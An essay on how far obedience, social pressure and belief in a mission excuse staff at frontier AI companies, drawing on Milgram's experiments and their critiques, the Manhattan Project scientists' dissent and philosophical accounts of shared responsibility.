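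Grzyb and Dolinski used the same cut-off in Poland in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025). When volunteers only tested the learner, 36 of 40 pressed all ten switches. In a second group, who first spent about eight minutes teaching him the answers, 31 of 40 did. That difference could be chance too, although the second group needed significantly more prompting. So people today still readily obey the early orders, but we don't know how many would go to 450 volts.

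*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined results from 21 of Milgram's own versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers in total, and found that 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum shock. The excuse that "most people would have done it" is therefore true of the famous version but not of the experiments as a whole. Explicit orders mattered most. When the experimenter told volunteers to increase the shocks, 49 per cent continued to the maximum, compared with 12 per cent when he let them choose the strength.

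Gina Perry, who co-wrote that analysis, had already searched Milgram's archive for her book *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012). She found that the experimenter often went well beyond the four set prompts and that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake. In Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire, only 56 per cent said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, though another 24 per cent thought he probably was.

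In 2019 Perry and colleagues reported, from an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, that volunteers who fully believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse to continue. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that the results shift attention to defiance and empathy. It also describes a study of 91 interviews held straight after the sessions, in which most of the obedient volunteers said they had thought the learner was not really being harmed. They had an obvious reason to say this after obeying, but the link between doubt and obedience suggests that some were telling the truth.

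If participants suspected the shocks were fake, their excuse was closer to ignorance than to obedience, and it was a weak one. Pressing the switch while a man screams because the shocks are probably fake is like pulling the trigger of a gun because it is probably unloaded. An engineer who thinks the warnings about AI are probably exaggerated has a similar problem. She needs to ask how probable that is, and what happens if she is wrong.

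In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) goes further and argues that Milgram constructed the lesson of "blind obedience" rather than discovered it. On this account, Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance, and his well-known film of the experiment played down the people who resisted. Lönnqvist still accepts that the studies show how strongly a situation can influence people, and an employee's excuse depends only on this more modest claim.

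### Giving up responsibility or sharing the goal

Milgram thought that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. Prozi's exchange with the experimenter fits this well, but the behaviour of many volunteers fits it less well. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter, points out that many tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers, which people who saw themselves as mere instruments would have no reason to do.

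The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who combined Milgram's results) and Stephen Reicher proposed a different explanation, called engaged followership. They argue that people carried on because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific project. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that many volunteers were proud to have contributed to the research. Supporters of this view also point out that the fourth of the experimenter's four prompts was the only outright order and the only one that failed.

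Grzyb and Dolinski are unconvinced. They reply that an authority's polite request can work as an order, and that the fourth prompt may have failed because it contradicted an assurance that volunteers could leave. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test as when they thought they were helping with science. They defend Milgram's theory but report a finding that fits it poorly. When Milgram asked volunteers to divide up the responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed fully assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves.

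A study of the original tapes raises another difficulty for engaged followership. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings to see whether volunteers had followed the memory test's procedure. Obedient volunteers broke it in 48.4 per cent of the shock sequences, while those who later quit had broken it in 30.6 per cent before they stopped. Obedient volunteers most often broke it by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't hear it. People who cared about the research would presumably have noticed that this ruined it. But the recordings can't show why volunteers broke the rules, and a person who believes in a project may still follow its rules badly under stress.

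Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have tried to measure how orders affect people without relying on what they say afterwards. In Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard's *Only giving orders?* (2018), volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the victims received real shocks. The researchers used temporal binding, an effect in which the interval between an action and its result seems shorter when the action is deliberate than when the movement is involuntary. They therefore treat the perceived interval as a sign of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own act.

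Caspar and colleagues found that people who were following orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. Commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to give a shock than when they gave it themselves. So when one person orders a shock and another gives it, both can feel less agency than if they had acted on their own.

This suggests that "I was only following orders" can be an honest report of how obeying feels. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time* notes that people might claim to feel less agency to escape blame, which is harder to do when agency is measured indirectly. But feeling less like the author of an act is different from having less control over it. A driver who has taken the same road for years may hardly notice changing gear, but she still controls the car. The effect also varies between people,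 and Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, looked for brain activity that might explain why some keep their sense of agency and responsibility under orders.

### If most people would comply, is complying excused?

The legal philosopher David Luban took up this question in "The Ethics of Wrongful Obedience" (2000), beginning with a 1970s lawsuit against the camera company Kodak. Mahlon Perkins, a senior lawyer for Kodak, falsely said he had destroyed documents that were in a suitcase in his office. Joseph Fortenberry, a junior lawyer who worked for him, knew the documents existed and did not expose the lie. Perkins later went to prison for a month.

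Luban attributes such silence, and the behaviour of Milgram's volunteers, to what he calls the corruption of judgement. The shocks rose by only 15 volts at a time, so a volunteer who refused to give 300 volts would have had to ask himself why 285 had been acceptable. It was more comfortable to decide that both were fine, and so each step changed the standard by which he judged the next.

AI companies also develop their models in small steps, with each model usually somewhat more capable than the last. An engineer who in 2020 would have refused to build today's model may never have faced that choice. Luban's explanation is a plausible account of how staff could become "frogboiled", as Elmore warns, though nobody has tested it at an AI company.

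Luban did not think that explaining wrongful obedience in this way excuses it. People whose judgement slips because they want to keep thinking well of themselves have contributed to the slip. But the explanation makes it easier to see how a decent person could go wrong without ever deciding to do something terrible. That is a reason to judge her less harshly than someone who knew from the start what she would end up doing and went ahead.

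In "Freedom, Responsibility and the Challenge of Situationism" (2005), the philosopher Dana Nelkin asks why such findings seem to threaten responsibility. Situationism is the view that people's circumstances explain much more of their behaviour than their characters do. If that is true, people may lack stable virtues and vices, but it isn't obvious that anyone needs stable traits to be responsible for an act. Nelkin thinks the more serious worry is that a situation might take away people's ability to recognise good reasons and act on them. On her view, people are responsible only if they have that ability, so a situation that removes it excuses them.

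The experiments show that many people fail to act on good reasons, which is different from being unable to. Fourteen of Milgram's first 40 volunteers refused under the same pressure as the rest, but the other 26 may have been different sorts of people who could not have refused. The version with two objectors is better evidence, because Milgram drew its volunteers from the same population and nine out of ten refused. Most people who would obey the experimenter when alone therefore seem able to refuse, given some help.

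Refusing alone seems to have been very hard for the volunteer, but not impossible. Someone might object that he could refuse only with help, just as a man might be able to lift a piano only with two friends. But the man needs his friends' strength, while the volunteer only had to stay in his chair and stop pressing switches. The only help the two actors gave was to set an example.

In later work Nelkin argued that people deserve less blame for failing to do the right thing when doing it would have taken unusual effort or sacrifice. So social pressure usually reduces blame rather than removing it. It would be a full excuse only if it destroyed a person's ability to respond to reasons, and Milgram's results don't show that it did.

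The fact that most people would comply does little by itself to excuse an employee who does. If most drivers speed past a school, each of them is still to blame. A high rate of failure is evidence that something is hard, but people may also fail because it is convenient or because nobody has ever criticised them for it.

Milgram's obedience experiments give critics a reason for modesty. He asked 110 people how they would behave in his experiment, and all of them said they would disobey at some point. Many were presumably wrong. A critic who is certain that she would have resigned from an AI company is making the same kind of prediction, and should be less confident. That doesn't make an engineer's conduct any better, since an act can be wrong even if the person who condemns it would have done it too.

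### When staff believe in the mission

The two explanations of obedience lead to different judgements about employees. An engineer who carries on because she can't bring herself to defy her manager is acting against her own values and has some claim to mitigation. If she carries on because she thinks the company's mission is right, pressure explains much less of what she does, and she has to defend that belief.

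One way to tell whether people are only obeying orders is to look at what they do when nobody is giving any. When Milgram let volunteers choose the strength of the shocks, the average was below 60 volts, and 38 of the 40 never went beyond 150. They plainly didn't want to hurt the learner. Researchers at frontier AI companies, however, often propose experiments, look for ways to train models faster and work late without being told to. To that extent, they can't use the volunteers' excuse that they acted only because they were ordered to.

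Coxon says Anthropic's staff race their rivals because they distrust them, which fits engaged followership better than the agentic state. If he is right, they are more responsible for their work than someone who acts only out of fear of her manager. Whether they are also more to blame depends on how well founded their belief in the mission is. As Zarkesh found, that belief may come in good part from colleagues who share it.

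The tapes suggest one way for an engineer to test her belief in the mission. Milgram's obedient volunteers always pressed the switch, but they neglected the steps that made the memory test meaningful. Suppose she says her company builds powerful models so that it can study how to make them safe. If the safety studies are postponed whenever a deadline is close but the training run never is, the mission is no longer a good explanation of what she and her colleagues are doing.

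### An hour in a laboratory and years in a job

Milgram's volunteers had little time to think, because the learner's protests began within minutes, and they had nobody to consult. Milgram listed both facts among the features that shaped their behaviour. An engineer can think about her work overnight or over several months and discuss it with people outside the company, so the pressure of the moment excuses her less. But years in a job create loyalties, friendships and habits that an hour with a stranger can't. She may also lose income or the right to stay in the country if she refuses, whereas the volunteers could leave and keep their money.

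The harm was also much clearer in the laboratory. A man in the next room was demanding to be let out, and a volunteer who believed the shocks were real had overwhelming reason to stop. An AI engineer is working from a disputed forecast of harm to people she will probably never meet. The experiments suggest that this distance makes it easier to carry on. But uncertainty about the harm may also be a legitimate reason to carry on, in which case she isn't simply obeying. We therefore can't measure obedience by counting the people who stay in such jobs.

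We also do not know whether AI staff would behave like Milgram's volunteers. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), a brain-imaging study of civilians and military personnel, notes that most research of its kind has used civilians, often university students, for whom obedience matters less than it does for soldiers. Engineers at frontier companies differ from both groups, because many are used to arguing with their managers and could easily find other work.

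Employees also have an advantage over Milgram's volunteers, who did not know what the experiment was testing. An engineer can read about it and take precautions, such as thinking about a request away from the person who made it and finding out whether two colleagues share her doubts. If she knows how social pressure works and takes no precautions, she has a weaker excuse than Prozi did.

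## What did the Manhattan Project's ordinary scientists do, and how have they been judged?

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had months or years in which to refuse, while Milgram's volunteers had less than an hour. Many of the scientists had joined only to get the bomb before Nazi Germany did. That reason disappeared before they had finished, so their story shows what people do when the case for dangerous work lapses before the work is done.

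### Who knew about the bomb

The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Tens of thousands worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in plants that separated the form of uranium a bomb needs. Many of the machine operators were young women just out of school, who turned knobs to keep needles within a marked range and did not know what the machines were for. Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer who helped run the project, later described a contest in which the operators produced more than a team of scientists, because the scientists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved.

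General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, insisted on compartmentalisation. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that this also limited dissent, because only a few people at any site knew enough to consider objecting. An operator at Oak Ridge has about as good an excuse as ignorance can provide. She knew she was helping the war effort, but hardly anyone had heard of an atomic bomb, and people who asked too many questions could lose their jobs.

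Many of the scientists had no such excuse. Those at Los Alamos, the closed town in New Mexico where scientists designed the bombs, knew what they were building. The town had 6,000 inhabitants by 1944, according to American Archive's *Day After Trinity*, a documentary transcript. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, recalls meetings at Oak Ridge and in Chicago about the political consequences of atomic energy.

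### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and spent months looking for a reason to justify working on it. He settled on deterrence, the idea that Hitler would not dare to use such a weapon if his enemies had one too. Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* records that he asked his old professor in Poland for advice. The professor left the decision to him but said he would not do such work himself. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat overcame his scruples and began research in Liverpool under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. He joined Chadwick at Los Alamos in early 1944.

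That March, Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies and were losing thousands of soldiers a day. The physicist Niels Bohr also warned Rotblat of a nuclear arms race after the war. But in later correspondence, quoted in the New York Review of Books, Rotblat said that Groves's remark had shocked him but had not made him leave. In late 1944, he decided to leave when Chadwick told him that Germany had no serious bomb project.

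The head of security at Los Alamos responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations on dates when he was elsewhere, and the security chief conceded the file was worthless. Officials still threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his papers disappeared on the way. He spent the rest of his scientific career in medical physics and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons.

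### A meeting at Los Alamos

A few months after Rotblat left, Robert Wilson put up notices for a meeting on "the impact of the gadget", as staff called the bomb. Wilson was a physicist of about thirty who led one of the laboratory's divisions, and he wanted to discuss why they were still building the bomb when Germany was nearly beaten. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he says that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway. In the interview he remembers about twenty people coming, though in the film he says between thirty and fifty.

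Oppenheimer came too and dominated the discussion. He argued that governments, which were about to set up the United Nations, shouldn't design a system for keeping the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. The scientists also suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war if nobody had demonstrated it. They agreed to go back and work harder than before.

The argument no longer applied after 26 June 1945, when governments signed the United Nations Charter, three weeks before the first bomb test. It also supported only showing the world a bomb, not dropping one on a city. Wilson later said he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked out when Germany surrendered. As he remembered it, leaving "simply was not in the air", and he and his colleagues had worked like automatons. He didn't know of anyone who had left or suggested it. Rotblat had left the same laboratory,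 so the order to keep quiet seems to have worked.

### Protest in Chicago

Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had more time to think because they had largely solved their main technical problems. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that younger staff organised discussions even though the army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

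In June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the government a report advising against a surprise atomic attack on Japan (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*). They thought such an attack would lose America the world's trust, start an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement to control the weapons. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory, forwarded the report but played it down in a covering note. The government's four scientific advisers, who included Compton and Oppenheimer, answered within days that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

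In July Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago staff. The 150 people who voted were about two-thirds of those eligible. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave the results:

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way most likely to bring a quick surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
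| Demonstrate it in America to Japanese representatives, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could claim the result, because about 85 per cent of voters preferred an alternative to immediate full use, while 87 per cent chose an option that allowed full use either immediately or later. The most popular option was vague, since a "military demonstration in Japan" might mean an explosion over an empty bay or one that destroyed a naval base and killed everyone there.

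Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the laboratory, had helped to start the American project because he feared a German bomb, but in 1945 he tried to stop the United States from using its own. His first petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked President Truman on 3 July to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. To win more support, he wrote a milder version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to weigh the moral questions even then. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed it. Twenty of the 70 had titles such as junior chemist or research assistant.

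The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the army stopped it, on the grounds that it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. It did not circulate at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller was supposed to collect signatures there, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it. Szilard gave the Chicago petition to Compton, who passed it to Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

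Szilard had expected his petition to fail. In his cover letter of July 4, 1945, he reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes. He found the Germans' defence that protest would have achieved nothing hardly acceptable, even though they would have risked their lives. He wrote that American scientists could speak out and risk only the displeasure of the people in charge.

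Szilard was a little too confident about that. On the day he wrote the letter, Groves was looking for evidence to use against him, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows. After the war, someone sorted the petition's signers into lists labelled "Important" and "Not Important", probably to retaliate against them. Few of the signers kept working on weapons. Some couldn't get security clearance, and others no longer wanted it. Still, these risks were far smaller than those a German faced for defying the Gestapo.

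### When the reason for joining disappears

Fear of a German bomb brought Rotblat and Wilson to Los Alamos, but the project's leaders had never depended on that reason. In May 1943, when the fear was still widespread, the committee that oversaw the work was already discussing an attack on a Japanese fleet, according to minutes that Byers cites. In March 1945 Groves recorded a conversation in which he and a senior War Department official agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also warned that backing away from using the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

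An employee's reason for joining an organisation can match the organisation's purpose for years, then lapse while her work continues unchanged. At Los Alamos, the pace increased after American intelligence learned that the German bomb effort had failed. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist there, said that when Germany surrendered nobody slowed down, because "the machinery had caught us in its trap". Richard Feynman admitted late in life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

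The war with Japan gave scientists a respectable new reason to continue, since it was still killing people and planners expected enormous losses if the Allies had to invade. Historians still argue over whether the bombs were necessary. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without them, but scientists did not have that finding in June 1945. A scientist who reconsidered the work in light of the Pacific war and decided that the bomb would save lives had a justification as serious as the original one, though it may have been wrong.

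But by their own accounts, few of them reconsidered whether to continue. They carried on and found new reasons for what they were already doing. One way to test such a reason is to ask whether it would have been enough to make the person join. Wilson had been a pacifist before the war, and it is hard to believe he would have moved to the desert in 1943 to build a bomb just so that the United Nations would be better informed.

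A good reason for joining the project therefore doesn't justify every later day of work on it. Once Wilson had strong evidence that the German threat was over, he needed another reason to continue. His youth, his exhaustion and the example of everyone around him are grounds for blaming him less, but they aren't reasons to continue. He seems to have judged himself in much the same way, and he gave up his security clearance after the war. Rotblat had an advantage over his colleagues because he had agonised over a single reason for taking part and knew what would invalidate it.

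An AI engineer may join a company because it promises to halt if it cannot control its models. If the company drops that promise, she is in a similar position, though she may find other good reasons to stay. The physicists had feared a competitor that never came near to building a bomb, so an engineer who joined only because a less careful rival might win needs to keep checking how close and how careless that rival is.

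### Why the others stayed

Rotblat thought the most common reason scientists stayed on the project was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and put off any debate until after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these scientists had a social conscience, but that they were a minority. The majority, he wrote, were not bothered by moral scruples and were "quite content to leave it to others to decide" how to use their work.

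That verdict is harsh, given that he had not been allowed to discuss the matter with them before he left. Some colleagues told him their reasons only years later. But he didn't claim to be a better man, and said he couldn't guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation. He also thought he had felt more responsible than the others because he had started his own bomb research in Britain, while other people had recruited them.

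Oppenheimer defended leaving the decision to others. Teller recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. In a November 1945 speech, quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), Oppenheimer said it was good to give mankind "the greatest possible power to control the world" and let it act by its own values.

This argument has some merit, because knowing nuclear physics doesn't make someone an expert in ending wars. But Oppenheimer had advised the government to use the bomb only a couple of weeks before he discouraged Teller from circulating a petition against it. He could answer that officials had asked for his advice and not for Teller's, and that his panel had disclaimed any special competence in politics. Even so, his rule mainly silenced people who disagreed with the policy. And no one had handed the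 bomb to mankind, since the public and almost all of Congress didn't know it existed. Szilard argued instead that this secrecy gave the few people who did know a greater responsibility to speak, because the public couldn't object to something it didn't know about.

Teller's letter to Szilard from that July, *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945), gives different reasons for doing nothing and doesn't mention Oppenheimer. Teller admits that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and says that the historical accident of having built it gave scientists no special say in its use. He thought their only duty was to get the facts to the public, and that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to do that.

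The philosopher John Forge takes a much stricter view of weapons scientists. In *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), he argues that scientists are responsible for what they could be expected to foresee as well as for what they intend. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), he argues that weapons research is wrong because it gives people the means to harm others, and that a good cause can hardly ever justify it because the design outlasts the cause. On this view, Rotblat's leaving when he did isn't enough, because he had already helped to create something that other people would keep long after Hitler was dead.

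Forge is right that knowledge can't be taken back, and this applies to a better method of training AI models as much as to a bomb. His conclusion is harder to accept for Britain in 1940. Had Germany been close to a bomb, a physicist who refused to work on a deterrent would have stayed out of weapons work but left everyone else exposed. It is better to treat the permanence of the design as a reason to demand strong evidence of an emergency before starting.

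### Was Rotblat the only one?

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The article in the New York Review of Books makes the same claim but adds "as far as I know". Some caution is sensible, because if security officers could make Rotblat hide his reason, they could have done the same to someone less famous. The claim also leaves out people who never joined, such as Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission and refused an invitation to work on the bomb.

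Rotblat's motives may have been more mixed than the usual account suggests. He admitted that his worry about his wife was real as well as convenient. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him, was surprised by his claim that Chadwick brought the news about Germany in October 1944, because the direct evidence came later. Rotblat insisted on the date and said Chadwick had access to earlier intelligence.

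Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gives two examples on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, of how participants' accounts of their own dissent can mislead. Teller sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, and *Martian Perspectives* (2012) contrasts that claim with Teller's letter to Szilard. Another post quotes an officer who believed that scientists wanted the Franck Report declassified to show that they had discussed the problems before the bombs fell. Rotblat's departure is not in dispute, but these examples are a reason not to treat him as the only person on the project with a conscience.

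### Do AI staff have a better excuse?

The Manhattan Project scientists had a much better reason to hurry than staff at frontier AI companies do. They were at war with a government that was murdering millions of people, and their own elected government had asked for their help. Frontier AI companies compete in peacetime and for profit. An engineer at Anthropic may fear a Chinese company or OpenAI, but OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive signed the same call for a way to slow down.

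The scientists were also less free than AI staff are. Some were soldiers, who could not resign. Rotblat could, but only after he answered a false charge of spying and agreed to hide his reason. He published his account forty years later, whereas Coxon explained his resignation to millions of people straight away. The scientists could not ask outsiders whether their fears about Germany were sound, while an AI engineer can discuss her company's rivals with people who work for them. No scientist at Los Alamos could have made a fortune from shares by staying until the bomb was ready.

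AI staff have a better excuse than the Manhattan Project's scientists for what they are making. An atomic bomb that worked as intended would kill many people, whereas an AI model that works as intended might help someone write software or find a treatment for a disease. The catastrophe that critics fear from AI would be a failure that nobody at the company wants. An engineer who has studied the arguments and honestly thinks the danger is tiny is therefore in a very different position from a physicist who knew he was building a bomb to drop on a city.

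An AI engineer's excuse that her product is not a weapon gets weaker the more seriously she takes the danger. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Hans Bethe and others worked through the physics and concluded that it could not. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligent AI, so the excuse offers little comfort to an engineer who shares Evan Hubinger's fears.

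An engineer at an AI company also has less reason than the Chicago scientists to think that protest is useless. One general could keep Szilard's petition from the president by holding on to it, but anyone could read *Pacing the Frontier* the day it came out. Rotblat's resignation did not delay the bomb, and hers may not delay a model, but no security officer will order her to give a false reason for leaving.

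## How should blame vary with rank, knowledge, influence and freedom to refuse?

General Groves and the machine operators at Oak Ridge all helped build the atomic bomb, but hardly anyone would blame them equally. It is harder to compare the people in between, who each had some knowledge, some influence and some freedom to leave.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands, and companies have it too.

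### Blaming the top or blaming everyone

One solution is to blame whoever is most senior in the chain of authority. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, an anonymous set of student notes on the article, Thompson objects that leaders only partly control the people below them. Leaders may even welcome this kind of blame. A politician who "accepts full responsibility" often ends the search for whoever was at fault early, and he suffers little because nobody believes he did the wrong himself. The head of an AI company could do the same after an accident.

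The opposite solution is to blame everyone in the organisation, or only the organisation itself. Thompson objects that this leaves no room for degrees of responsibility, since an official who protested against a bad policy would be as responsible as one who promoted it. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives the example of the 9/11 Commission, which deliberately blamed no individuals. One of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson finds the commission's choice understandable, but thinks that a report which ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers.

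Thompson prefers to judge each person by two tests. A person is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The first test determines only whether they are responsible, while the second can also determine how responsible they are. Thompson rejects the excuse that "someone else would have done it" because it would also clear every possible replacement, leaving nobody responsible. He adds that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they didn't choose their options. Aristotle's sea captain must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but he still decides which. Similarly, an executive who says that competition forces her company to build stronger models can still decide how long to test them.

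In *The Quest for Responsibility*, Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compares four ways to assign responsibility for what an organisation does. Outsiders can hold the organisation responsible as if it were a person, its leader on everyone's behalf, every member for everything it does, or each individual for her own part. Bovens considers the last the most promising, but only if individuals have a real opportunity to behave responsibly, so he also discusses refusal, resignation and whistleblowing.

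If an AI company hides its test results from most of its engineers and dismisses those who share them, that condition makes it unfair to blame the engineers for failing to warn the public. The company's leaders are then also to blame for taking away the opportunity to do so. But an engineer who has safe ways to object and never uses them can't complain that Bovens's standard is unfair to her.

### Does rank matter in itself?

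Rank may be only a sign of the other three factors. Senior people usually know more, have more influence and can better afford to leave. The judges in the High Command case took this view when they disregarded a field marshal's rank and asked whether he had power over policy. By the same reasoning, a co-founder with a senior title but no say over training would be less to blame for a reckless training run than a researcher whose advice the chief executive always follows.

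Rank can add to blame even when two people have the same knowledge, influence and freedom to refuse. Suppose a head of research and a visiting adviser both notice that the company is about to skip a test for dangerous abilities. Both understand the test, and either could save it with one email to the chief executive and lose nothing by sending it, but neither does. The head is more to blame because it is her job to make sure that the tests happen, and other people were relying on her to do it. Likewise, a lifeguard who ignores a drowning child is more to blame than another strong swimmer on the beach who does the same.

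Thompson gives a similar reason for judging leaders more strictly. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, yet still count as one of its most important causes because he neglected his duty. This holds even if he did not foresee the particular mistake, as long as he should have known that such mistakes were likely, for instance because his staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. An AI executive who rewards teams for early releases has the same reason to expect shortcuts, so "nobody told me" is a worse excuse for her than for an engineer.

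Rank matters in itself, but mainly for what people fail to do. If the head of research and a junior colleague both falsify a test result, the head's title adds less to her blame than it would for a failure to act, because everyone has a duty not to falsify results. The duty to act also depends on the particular post, not its seniority. A junior tester whose job is to report dangerous results has a duty that the vice-president for sales lacks.

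Thompson wants organisations to create such duties on purpose. He argues that the harm may exceed what individuals can fairly be blamed for, because much of it came from the way the organisation worked. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers reach such conclusions too quickly, but Thompson's remedy is sensible whoever is right. He would appoint named overseers to watch for flaws in the organisation's structure and get them corrected, so that everyone knows in advance whom to blame if the flaws go uncorrected. The overseers need both knowledge and independence, which can conflict.

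At Anthropic, knowledge and influence conflict with independence. The officials who judge the risks know the models well but also help to run the business, while the more independent trustees have no authority over strategy.

Naming one overseer may also mean sparing other people. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024), an economic model of teamwork, finds that declaring one member responsible can stop colleagues from hiding behind each other, but only if the rest of the team is safe from sanctions. A company might therefore have good reason to discipline only the manager who signed off the tests, but that wouldn't make her colleagues innocent.

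### How people actually assign blame

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley said he had carried out his captain's orders. In 1971 a court martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 people. The army also tried men above and below him, but only Calley was convicted. The social psychologists Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton point out in *The My Lai Massacre*, the opening chapter of their book *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), that some of Calley's own men refused his orders to shoot. As their officer, he could hardly claim to be less able than they were to see that something was wrong.

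Many Americans sided with Calley anyway. In a telephone poll of 522 adults reproduced by Digital History, only 11 per cent approved of the verdict. Another 15 per cent disapproved because they thought what happened was not a crime, and 56 per cent disapproved because they thought many other people shared the responsibility. Seventy per cent thought Calley was a scapegoat for those above him. Some of these people may have wanted his superiors to stand trial as well. Others may have thought his superiors' guilt reduced his own, which follows only if responsibility is a fixed quantity.

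Kelman and Hamilton surveyed 990 Americans about Calley's case, according to *The Social Psychology of Authority*, Tyler's (1990) review of their book. Some respondents denied that Calley was responsible, because he had done what his role required. Others held that people answer for the consequences of their actions even under orders. Education was the strongest predictor, and better-educated people were more likely to hold a subordinate responsible and to say they would have refused to shoot. Most AI researchers are highly educated, so if that pattern holds for them, many would reject "I was told to" as an excuse for someone else. But Tyler notes that Kelman and Hamilton's theory explained very little of the variation in people's views, and what people say about obedience is a poor guide to what they do.

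A later study took the question into ordinary workplaces. Hamilton and Sanders (1995), in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, surveyed about 600 people in each of Washington, Moscow and Tokyo. In one story, a car company under time pressure skimps on testing a new design, and a defect later injures several people. The researchers varied whether the story was about a design engineer or the head of the team, and whether he acted alone, went along with colleagues or followed instructions. These are the average responsibility ratings in Washington, on a scale from 0 to 100:

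| What he did | Design engineer | Head engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by himself | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| Went along with colleagues | 53.0 | 70.3 |
| Followed instructions from above | 44.5 | 58.9 |

Rank made almost no difference when each man decided by himself. It mattered only when other people were involved, because respondents accepted social pressure as an excuse from the engineer much more readily than from his boss. In Tokyo the engineer's rating fell even further, from 74.0 when he acted alone to 36.6 when he followed orders.

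These results fit the idea that people treat rank as a sign of freedom, but they can't prove it, because the head engineer in the story had more freedom as well as higher rank. Hamilton and Sanders gave him only a general policy and gave the junior man a specific order, because that is how companies usually work.

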